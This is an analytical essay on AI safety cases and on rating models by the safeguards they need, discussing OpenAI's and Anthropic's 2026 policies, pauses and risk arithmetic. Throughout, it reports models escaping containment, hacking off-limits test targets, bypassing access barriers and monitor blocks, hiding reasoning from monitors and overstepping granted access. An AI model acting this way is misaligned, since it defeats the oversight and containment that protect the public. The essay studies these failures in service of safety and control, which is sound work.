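A safety case sets out the argument behind a judgement about remaining risk. It always covers a particular use, so a developer might have a good case for letting fifty employees use a model but none for releasing it to the public. Safety cases are established in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to write and share them, and to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

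OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the complicated ways in which new abilities emerge make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

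OpenAI's guidelines cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Bu Shuqing describes the review process in *OpenAI Releases Safety Guidelines for AI Training*, an article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

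The required dissent is a sensible precaution against people finding the evidence convincing because they want to proceed. But everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI, and the company was only beginning to put the guidelines into practice when it published them.

In November OpenAI described how its protection changes as more people get access to a model. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three Stages of Safeguards for AI in Development* (2026) summarizes the stages:

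| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, for ordinary work | Training to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Outside people and organizations | Training to behave as intended, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

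An incident on September 20 shows why OpenAI relies on several safeguards. An agent in training found a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The isolation had failed, but monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the run still took two and a half hours. A safety case that counted the monitoring but left out this delay would have underestimated the remaining risk. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

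### Absolute and marginal risk

Remaining risk can mean absolute risk, which is all the risk from a model with its safeguards on, or marginal risk, which is the amount the model adds to the risk people would face without it. If attackers can already get nearly as much help from another model, a new one may have high absolute risk but low marginal risk.

Marginal risk is the right measure for some decisions. Withholding a useful model from the public protects nobody if criminals can do the same harm with a free one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a limit on marginal risk, under which the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

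But arguments from marginal risk can also make a dangerous model look acceptable. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, and attackers use them to cause 0.05 severe events a year. If either company withdrew its model, the attackers would switch to the other and cause the same harm. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although the two models together account for all 0.05 events.

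The risk can also build up gradually. If each new model adds 10 percent to the risk left by the models before it, each addition looks small, but after twenty releases the total is 6.7 times its starting level. Measuring from a fixed baseline, such as the world before generative AI, prevents this because every company has to count the whole increase.

This objection applies to OpenAI's policy, which sometimes lets it relax its safeguards after another developer releases an equally dangerous model. The policy requires that the overall risk not rise meaningfully, but this is a marginal test, and it becomes easier to pass as the other developer's model becomes more dangerous. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all companies together, and they recommend more standard methods so that governments can see the total. Anthropic's pilot avoided the problem by reporting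 absolute levels of risk.

### Does good control hide dependence on safeguards?

Someone who saw only how well Daniel feels might think he doesn't need his high-dose inhaler. A low remaining risk can likewise lead people to think a model doesn't need its safeguards. When OpenAI released Astra with exploit-writing blocked, the model still had Critical hacking ability.

With S₃, the invented model from the previous section causes 0.00008 severe events a year, just under the tolerable 0.0001. A translation program might have the same remaining risk with no safeguards. If the model lost its safeguards, it would cause 0.05 severe events a year, while the program's risk would stay the same.

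Even short failures matter. If the figure of 0.00008 assumes that S₃ is always working, the model goes over the limit once S₃ has been off for about 0.04 percent of the time:

> (0.0001 − 0.00008) ÷ (0.05 − 0.00008) ≈ 0.0004

That is about three and a half hours a year. Anthropic's classifiers were off for eleven months, but only for contractors, a group presumably much less likely than the public to include a terrorist.

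A careful estimate of the remaining risk would include the chance that safeguards fail, but it would not show which safeguards keep the risk low.

The best reply is to report the risk, the safeguards and how much the risk depends on them together, much as GINA recommends recording a patient's treatment alongside their asthma control. For the invented model, a developer could write, "The risk is 0.00008 severe events a year as an online service with S₃, and 0.05 without safeguards. It exceeds the tolerable level if S₃ is off for more than three and a half hours a year." Anthropic does part of this when it rates the chance of stopping harm separately from the chance that misalignment exists.

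I think this reply works, but it requires more than one rating. The figure without safeguards describes much the same danger as a raw capability rating, and news stories may still report only the word "low". The description still has to include the remaining risk, because people could know the model's abilities and the safeguards it needs without knowing whether they are protected now.

### Estimating rare catastrophes

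In practice, nobody can estimate the remaining risk of a catastrophe very accurately. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aircraft engineers can support such figures with long records of how parts fail, but AI developers have no comparable records. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about an event that might happen once in 10,000 years.

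In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered risk estimates highly unreliable. They also warned that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Acceptable risk would still guide the thresholds, but most decisions would depend on capabilities, which testers can measure.

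Caputo and colleagues report that experts in 2025 discussions were more hopeful about estimating risk numerically. The experts recommended estimating the probability and severity of harm wherever possible, and repeating the assessment from before training until after release. The estimates should take account of the model's abilities, what attackers can do, and where people use the model. Government institutes could supply threat information that companies lack.

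Caputo and colleagues thought cybersecurity particularly suitable for this, partly because organizations already report attacks and partly because models would probably break into weak systems before hardened ones, causing minor harms before major ones. AISI's results support this order but suggest that the warning may be short, since only months passed between the first successful attack on its easy network and attacks on its hardest.

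For dangers such as losing control of an AI system, where the margin of error would be too large, the experts recommended describing representative scenarios. The top tier would be a scenario that had fully occurred, and lower tiers would cover partial versions of it. If even scenarios were impractical, the experts would fall back on tiers based on capability.

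## Where needed safeguards and raw capability give different ratings

A model that can do more harm usually needs stronger safeguards, so ratings by raw capability and by needed safeguards often agree. They can differ because risk also depends on who uses the model, how it behaves, and how well people have protected the things it might attack.

### The same model for different users

GPT-6 Astra has one capability rating, Critical, but OpenAI gives different groups different access to it. The table combines the plans OpenAI announced on September 1, the limits on the public version that Android Central reported, and the protections for staff use that OpenAI describes in the system card.

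| Who uses Astra | What OpenAI allows | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | Less help with borderline cyber requests than other accounts get | Stricter refusals, and monitoring that takes in more context |
| Other members of the public | Defensive work such as reviewing code, but not creating exploits | Refusals, classifiers, and monitoring for unauthorized actions by the model |
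| A few testers, then trusted users in Daybreak Blue | Advanced cybersecurity work | Control over who gets access |
| OpenAI's staff | Internal work, such as coding | Encrypted weights, tests of the model's behaviour before wider use, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work |

A rating by needed safeguards would apply to each row separately, whereas the capability rating covers them all. That rating describes a version most users can't use, because the hacking scores in OpenAI's announcement come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

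The number of users affects the risk even if nobody checks who they are. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack. A public service with 10 million users would have about 100 attackers, while a group of 500 people picked at random would probably have none. But attackers would try to join the smaller group, so the developer would still have to check applicants carefully, especially because anyone who got in would have the more dangerous version.

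Whether an access limit counts as a safeguard depends on what the developer intends. If OpenAI wants to offer exploit-writing to everyone but finds that only a vetted group can have it safely, vetting is a safeguard that the public offering needs. If OpenAI instead builds a tool for fifty security engineers, the small group is part of the intended use. A developer could abuse this distinction by claiming that it had always intended every restricted release to be restricted, which would make its models appear to need very little protection. It should therefore also publish a rating for the widest use it has in mind.

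OpenAI's staff are a much smaller group than the public, but they give the model access to valuable code and computers. When OpenAI simulated this kind of work, Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave an automated process broader permissions than the task required. The main safeguards for staff use therefore deal with the model's own actions. Models still in training need another kind of protection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that these models may not have finished their safety and alignment training, and describes the offline environments the company built for them. Because public, internal and research use each need a different kind of protection, it would be hard to say which needs the most overall.

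The tiers show which safeguards OpenAI applies, and these may be more than Astra needs. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that they can interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that the limits will stop some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI has started with strong safeguards, as a doctor might start an asthma patient on a high dose, and does not yet know how far it can reduce them.

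### A more capable model that behaves better

Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's tests it is much less likely to break into things it shouldn't. The clearest evidence comes from a test OpenAI designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a target system.

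OpenAI chose the hardest ExploitGym exercises and put a second flag in the software that runs the test, which the model was not supposed to attack. Retrieving this flag took about as much work as some of the easier exercises, so cheating was an attractive option for a model stuck on the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the off-limits targets in 56 percent of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3 percent of runs and so had many chances to cheat.

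This result is encouraging, but the test was narrow. It used two planted services in one type of exercise, and OpenAI cautions that it does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. Zero observed failures also doesn't rule out rare ones. A model that misbehaved in 1 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures in 300. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though its training penalized cheating in other tasks. Astra may also have recognized some tests as tests, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges for its alignment results as a whole.

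OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, as it had before the Hugging Face break-in, so the 56 percent figure also doesn't describe GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary use. OpenAI later tested those safeguards against the same kind of attack and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI already had the safeguards that GPT-5.6 Sol needed.

Astra did less well in OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, where models ran into barriers such as an "access denied" message. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the results show that Astra does not always respect a limit.

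Another set of workplace tests comes closer to measuring which safeguards each model needs. The models used email, project management, sales software and similar tools, and OpenAI counted harmful outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorized purchases. It ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions about when the model must ask the user for approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
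|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Harmful outcomes with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better without the confirmation policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. Suppose a company would accept harmful outcomes in 5 percent of these deliberately difficult tests. To meet that limit, GPT-5.6 Sol would need the policy and further safeguards against this danger, while Astra, the more capable model, would not need the policy.

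However, a failure by Astra could be worse. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol had about five and a half times as many harmful outcomes as Astra. If Astra did more than five and a half times as much damage in an average failure, it would still be the riskier model. These tests don't measure the damage per failure, which would depend on the work. A mistaken purchase costs the same whichever model makes it, but an agent that tries to break into a computer does more damage if it is a skilled hacker.

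Despite Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI added a new monitoring system to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, so the same monitoring may catch less.

The comparison for misuse is also mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates Astra's advantage, because the attackers built the prompts to defeat earlier models, although half came from an attacker OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. When a jailbreak succeeds, Astra can give a criminal far more help than Sol can. Astra therefore needs less protection than its predecessor in some respects, but there is no good evidence that it needs less overall.

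### Is alignment training part of the model or a safeguard?

Astra's restraint comes from alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. In the comparison with asthma, this training could count as part of the patient, which would mean that Astra needs less treatment. It could also count as part of the treatment, in which case Astra may be a more dangerous model that has already been treated heavily.

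OpenAI calls alignment training "one layer of safety" and lists it with monitoring among the protections against unauthorized actions. But it also writes that its monitoring safeguards "cannot replace good alignment of our models", as if alignment were separate from safeguards. And when its testers measure a model's behaviour without safeguards, they switch off the classifiers and monitoring but leave the effects of alignment training in place.

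The rating depends heavily on whether alignment training counts as a safeguard or as part of the model. Suppose a model would cause 0.05 severe events a year without alignment training and 0.0005 with it, and the tolerable level is 0.0001. If the training is a safeguard, the model needs a 500-fold reduction in risk, and the training provides a 100-fold reduction. If the training is part of the model, the required reduction is only 5-fold. In both cases the remaining risk is the same, and the developer still has to reduce it 5-fold.

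A developer might mistakenly count alignment training twice by measuring the risk of the aligned model, 0.0005, and then dividing by 100 because alignment is on its list of safeguards. The result, 0.000005, would appear to be well below the limit, when the true risk was five times the limit.

Doctors can stop a drug to find out whether a patient has recovered or the drug is controlling the disease. Some patients who stopped mepolizumab had severe attacks again, which showed that the drug had been controlling their asthma. The nearest equivalent for AI is asking whether someone could undo the model's alignment training. A customer of an online service can't retrain the model, so for that use it is reasonable to treat alignment as part of the model. If someone steals or downloads the weights, alignment is a safeguard that they might remove within a day by retraining the model.

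This test works best for refusals, which developers usually add late in training. It is harder to apply to the rest of Astra's alignment, because OpenAI worked on that throughout training, from choosing data for the first stage to grading answers in the last. A finished, untreated Astra never existed, so nobody can measure how dangerous one would have been. A tester could retrain a copy to misbehave, but the copy's behavior would come partly from the retraining.

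How alignment is counted also affects developers' incentives. If alignment always counted as a safeguard, building a model that stayed within its instructions wouldn't lower its risk rating, because the rating would describe a hypothetical version that didn't. If alignment always counted as part of the model, a developer could lower the rating by training the model to do well on alignment tests, even if it behaved badly elsewhere. The second problem is more serious because a rating that is too low could cause harm.

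A sensible rule would be to count alignment as part of the model only for uses in which the developer controls the weights, and only to the extent that tests not used in training support it. OpenAI built one such test after Astra's training was complete, to measure how models respond when a monitor blocks a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. When rating the risks from stolen or published weights, the developer should assume that an attacker will remove the alignment.

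### Better defences outside the model

The safeguards a model needs can also change while the model stays the same, because hackers can do less when software flaws have been fixed. The invented model in the earlier tables needed S₃ because S₂ would leave 0.002 severe events a year. If better-maintained software prevented 95 percent of those events, S₂ would leave 0.0001, which is just within the limit. The model's rating would then fall from 3 to 2, although it would be as good at hacking as before.

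Prompt updates do much more to reduce the safeguards needed for a model that exploits known flaws than for one that keeps finding new ones. People who keep their browsers up to date are protected against the 20 recently disclosed Chrome flaws in OpenAI's test, but not against the two unreported ones that Astra found along the way. OpenAI was reporting those two to the software's maintainers, but a fix protects users only after it has been written and installed.

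Vaccines and drugs have a similar effect on biological risk. If a country stocks enough of a good treatment for a disease, a terrorist who spread that disease would probably kill fewer people, so a model that could help make the pathogen would need weaker safeguards. This applies mainly to known threats, which OpenAI's High level covers. An existing drug might not work against the new kind of threat that the Critical level describes.

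A model that crossed OpenAI's High threshold for biology would remain High however good treatments became, because the threshold's baseline is the tools of 2021. This makes it easier to compare models over several years, but it makes the rating less useful for deciding how much protection a model needs today.

A developer that relies on outside defences has to consider whom they protect. A large bank may install a security update within hours, while a small hospital may use outdated software for years. Wealthy countries may have stocks of a drug that poorer countries can't afford. Since a model offered online can help people attack targets almost anywhere, its rating should take account of the worst-protected people it could endanger. Defences can also weaken as stocks expire or software makers introduce new flaws, so the developer has to review the rating even if the model stays the same.

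Safeguards and outside defences can work against each other. OpenAI wants models with advanced cyber abilities to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do, but a classifier that blocks legitimate requests can leave flaws unfixed for longer. Tiered access can ease this conflict by giving trusted defenders a model several months before the public. They can then fix some of the flaws that the model would help attackers find, and the public release may need lighter safeguards. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws, and an attacker with another company's model may exploit them first.

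### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the available safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can strip out the refusals and share the result, so the remaining safeguards have to withstand the most skilled person who might want to remove them.

Filtering the training data gives some protection that remains after a model is published, but it will not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model, which will get the top grade for publication. The same model might need only S₃ as an online service. Its raw capability is the same in both cases, so a capability rating alone would not distinguish the plan the developer can make tolerably safe from the one it should abandon.

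A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't strengthen the safeguards later, because it can't recall the copies that thousands of people have made. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes too little can increase the dose, and OpenAI can tighten Astra's safeguards if it finds them too weak. If better tools later bring out more of the published model's abilities, its risk will rise, and the only way to reduce it will be to improve defences elsewhere. The developer therefore has to know before publishing how the model will behave after people have removed whatever safeguards they can.

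### Four invented models

The following models and figures are invented. The capability score is out of 100, and the tolerable risk is the same for every model, so that differences in rating come only from the models and their uses. The rating is based on S₁, S₂ and S₃ reducing risk by factors of 5, 25 and 625, as in the earlier table.

| Model and use | Capability score | Severe events per year without safeguards | Tolerable level | Required reduction | Rating by needed safeguards |
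|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tool for fifty security engineers | 90 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 times | 1 |
| B: public online service; rarely exceeds its instructions; most targets well protected | 75 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 times | 2 |
| C: public online service; often exceeds its instructions; most targets well protected | 60 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 times | 3 |
| D: published weights; many targets run old software that nobody updates | 45 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 2,000 times | 5 (top grade) |

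The models rank A, B, C, D by capability and in the reverse order by needed safeguards. Model D is the weakest, but anyone can use it, and many of the computers it can attack are badly protected. It gets the top grade because S₃ and S₄ depend on keeping control of the weights. Even if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data and this cut the risk tenfold, the model would still cause 0.02 severe events a year, 200 times the tolerable level.

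Because the tolerable level is the same for every model, ranking the models by required reduction gives the same order as ranking them by risk without safeguards. The rating also takes into account whether the developer can achieve that reduction. C and D both look alarming in the third column, but only C's developer can bring the risk down enough with existing safeguards.

The figures so far leave out theft, which matters most for Model A. Its fifty engineers may be entirely trustworthy, but a thief would get the most capable model of the four. Suppose that theft would add the following risks if the developers did nothing to protect the weights:

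| Model | Added risk from theft | Total risk | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.0502 | 502 times |
| B | 0.02 | 0.022 | 220 times |
| C | 0.005 | 0.025 | 250 times |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 2,000 times |

Theft adds no risk for D because its weights are already public. Model A now needs a larger reduction than B or C, so the order is no longer completely reversed. Nearly all of A's extra protection would have to come from securing its weights, since stricter refusals would hinder the engineers without reducing the risk. Capability ratings are therefore a better guide to protection against theft than to the other safeguards, which is another reason to rate the two separately.

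### Two pauses

Developers sometimes conclude only that a model's current safeguards are not enough. This could mean that no available safeguards would be enough, as with Model D, or that the developer hasn't yet applied the right ones properly. Asthma specialists make the same distinction between severe asthma and difficult-to-treat asthma.

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused work on its most capable models, after an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the models with tools. OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed that its repairs worked and finished further adversarial testing. The public versions of ChatGPT were not affected.

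Much of this resembles difficult-to-treat asthma, because the faults were in how OpenAI had applied its safeguards. The isolation had a gap that OpenAI could close. A planned automatic shutdown also failed, so the run continued until someone stopped it by hand. These faults did not show that isolation and monitoring were too weak when they worked.

Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026) reports a detail that fits less well: the training already penalized escapes of this kind, and the model escaped anyway. OpenAI decided not to resume that run and planned a new one with more alignment work. So one treatment had failed for that model, but this doesn't show that the model was untreatable. OpenAI may have found it easier to train a replacement, an option doctors don't have, than to work out how to contain the model it had.

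OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new containment. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences. The work shows that the earlier containment had more room for improvement than the single gap suggested, and that a more capable model can need stronger containment just because it is better at finding gaps.

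OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a similar pause. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, which gave the company time to find out what was wrong, and used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment.

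Anthropic announced its own pause on November 30, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the main passage. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", because the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thinks more capable models require. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

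Johnson and some other reporters conflated this with a separate decision described in the same essay, to delay the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the company wanted time to protect the weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of people from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

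The release pause looks like undertreated asthma, since Anthropic named the safeguard that was too weak and set about improving it. We can infer only that general release of the models needs better classifiers than Anthropic had in November. Slightly better classifiers may be enough, or even the strongest safeguards may fail, just as a patient still wheezing on Step 3 may need only a somewhat higher dose or may not respond to even the strongest treatment.

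Amodei is confident that safeguards will work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices developers and societies make, and that the right ones can make the risks "very small". He believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

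In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection is good because the classifiers' past success with weaker models doesn't show that better classifiers will be enough for stronger ones. But Mowshowitz also accepts that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems apart from their economic and social effects, so the disagreement is mainly about models that don't exist yet.

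Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more pessimistic about those. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. Using its model, the group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That estimate matters little for the release pause, since six weeks might well be enough to improve a classifier. But if Lifland is right about superintelligence, a superintelligent model would belong in the top grade for years, even if a good enough safeguard was possible in principle.

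The top grade should therefore be dated and mean that no safeguards available at that time are enough. Doctors stopped calling severe asthma "refractory" after biologics began to control it, and a new safeguard could likewise change an AI model's rating. Until then, the developer shouldn't go ahead, because it makes no practical difference to the public whether the missing safeguard is impossible or just unfinished.

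The distinction affects what the developer does next, but AI companies have no equivalent of GINA's rule for grading asthma that stays uncontrolled through several months of the strongest treatment. Without a similar limit, a company could keep describing a model as almost ready for years. A developer would have evidence that safeguards can't make a model safe enough if it had applied its strongest ones, confirmed that they were working, and still found too much risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported this about a paused model. A cautious developer would provisionally give a paused model the top grade for the use it had paused, and lower the grade only when a particular set of safeguards had passed testing.

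## What happened to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic has come closer than any other developer to rating a model's danger by the safeguards it requires. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. The rules relied on numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, and the levels had lost most of their original purpose.

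### One number for the model and its safeguards

In the first version of Anthropic's policy, a level described both a kind of model and the safeguards for it. An ASL-3 model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, much as severe asthma is asthma that needs the strongest treatment. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a series of if-then commitments. If a model's capabilities passed a certain point, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

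Although the levels referred to safeguards, Anthropic assigned them by testing capability. It decided in advance which safeguards would suit which abilities, like a doctor who prescribes from a chart of symptoms. It didn't put a model behind ASL-2 safeguards and move up to ASL-3 after finding that too much risk remained. The history of the levels is therefore good evidence about what happens when a company ties a rating to required safeguards, but weaker evidence about finding those requirements by trial.

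Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and promised to define each new level before its models needed it. It already expected that a single company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by governments. It hoped that by the time those safeguards were needed, the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

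### Separating the safeguards from the model

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe models. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an ASL now meant only a group of technical and operational safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determined when the company had to adopt them.

This allowed Anthropic to match safeguards to particular dangers. ASL-3 had a security standard against theft of the weights and a deployment standard against misuse, and a model could need one without the other. The deployment standard also varied with the users. A model open to the public had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, while access controls and monitoring were enough for staff and sufficiently trusted customers.

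Anthropic removed one trigger for ASL-3. Under the 2023 policy, a model would have needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could copy itself and survive on its own to a certain degree. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would not require the safeguards themselves. It said it had chosen the old threshold before it understood the threats well, and now believed that abilities at that level did not need ASL-3.

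This is the reasoning behind rating a model by the safeguards it needs. But whereas a doctor tests a lower dose on the patient, Anthropic lowered the requirement based on its own analysis of the threats. The analysis may well have been right, since the 2023 threshold was admittedly a guess, but it was an opinion that relieved the company of a duty.

Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the first policy. On its policy page, Anthropic lists four shortfalls:

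| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days late | Clarified the interval and lengthened it from three months to six |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it could do this |
| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area weren't designed to show that a model was still a set distance below the threshold | Revised the policy, because it couldn't predict that distance confidently |

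Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and none looks serious. But in three cases it responded by changing the rule, and in at least two of those, the new rule was easier to follow. Other changes made the policy stricter. The company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and could no longer rely on the model's failing a test chosen in advance.

The next revision, in March 2025, weakened the idea of successive levels. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two, one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. It dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before reaching the one below, explaining that capability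 thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

Any single scale has this difficulty. A model might be able to do a junior researcher's work long before it could help a state build a weapon, or the other way round, so there is no obvious next level to define. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This was a more sensible way to organize the dangers, but it gave up a deadline that would have let outsiders point out that the definition of ASL-4 was overdue.

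### Claude Opus 4 gets a provisional rating

Anthropic used ASL-3 for the first time on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this danger for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but the model had improved enough in this area that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule it out. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, and it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 on the same day.

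This rating was provisional, as Anthropic said. The company acted before it knew how much protection was necessary, as OpenAI later did with Astra.

The safeguards followed a plan that Anthropic had published in October 2024. Against misuse, it planned four layers:

- access controls, so that vetted users with a good reason could have lighter restrictions
- classifiers that check requests and answers as they appear
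- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better model
- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and quickly repairing the safeguards

To protect the weights, the plan required more than one person to authorize access and included decoy weights to expose intruders. The restrictions on users applied only to help with weapons of these kinds, so most people would rarely notice them.

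Anthropic later counted this as the policy's main success. It credits the ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and reports that it could apply the standard at reasonable cost. This is good evidence that requiring a safety level can get safeguards built, but it doesn't show that a company has applied them everywhere. The classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for a period that began in the same month ASL-3 took effect.

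A firm rating should eventually replace a provisional one, but this never quite happened. By February 2026 Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Asthma doctors have an easier task because the patient's disease usually stays much the same while they adjust the dose.

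Keeping the safeguards on was the right response to this uncertainty. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" persuaded fewer people than a clear finding would have.

### The insiders left out of the security standard

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old version already did not require Anthropic to stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from stealing the model's weights. The new version also dropped the requirement to stop any other insider working for a state, or sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

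Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not call for this protection. Its main fear about weapons was that many people would get access to a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It reasoned that few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which could happen without theft.

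The argument has a weakness, because one employee could steal the weights and publish them, giving large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Theft may be less likely than a jailbreak and still be too likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that jailbreaks would cause 0.01 severe events a year, insider theft would cause 0.0005, and the tolerable level is 0.0001. The risk from theft is then a twentieth of the risk from jailbreaks. If good classifiers cut the jailbreak risk to 0.00005, protection against insiders becomes more important, because theft is now ten times the jailbreak risk and is five times the tolerable level on its own.

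The timing also supports the critics' charge that Anthropic adjusts its requirements to what it can achieve. The timing could be innocent, though, because people read a standard more closely when they are about to apply it and may then find requirements that serve no purpose. In the changelog, Anthropic justifies the change only by the protection needed against the threats and doesn't discuss whether it could have met the older standard, so an outsider can't tell whether it removed the safeguard because it was unnecessary or because it was inconvenient.

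### Version 3.0 gives up fixed lists

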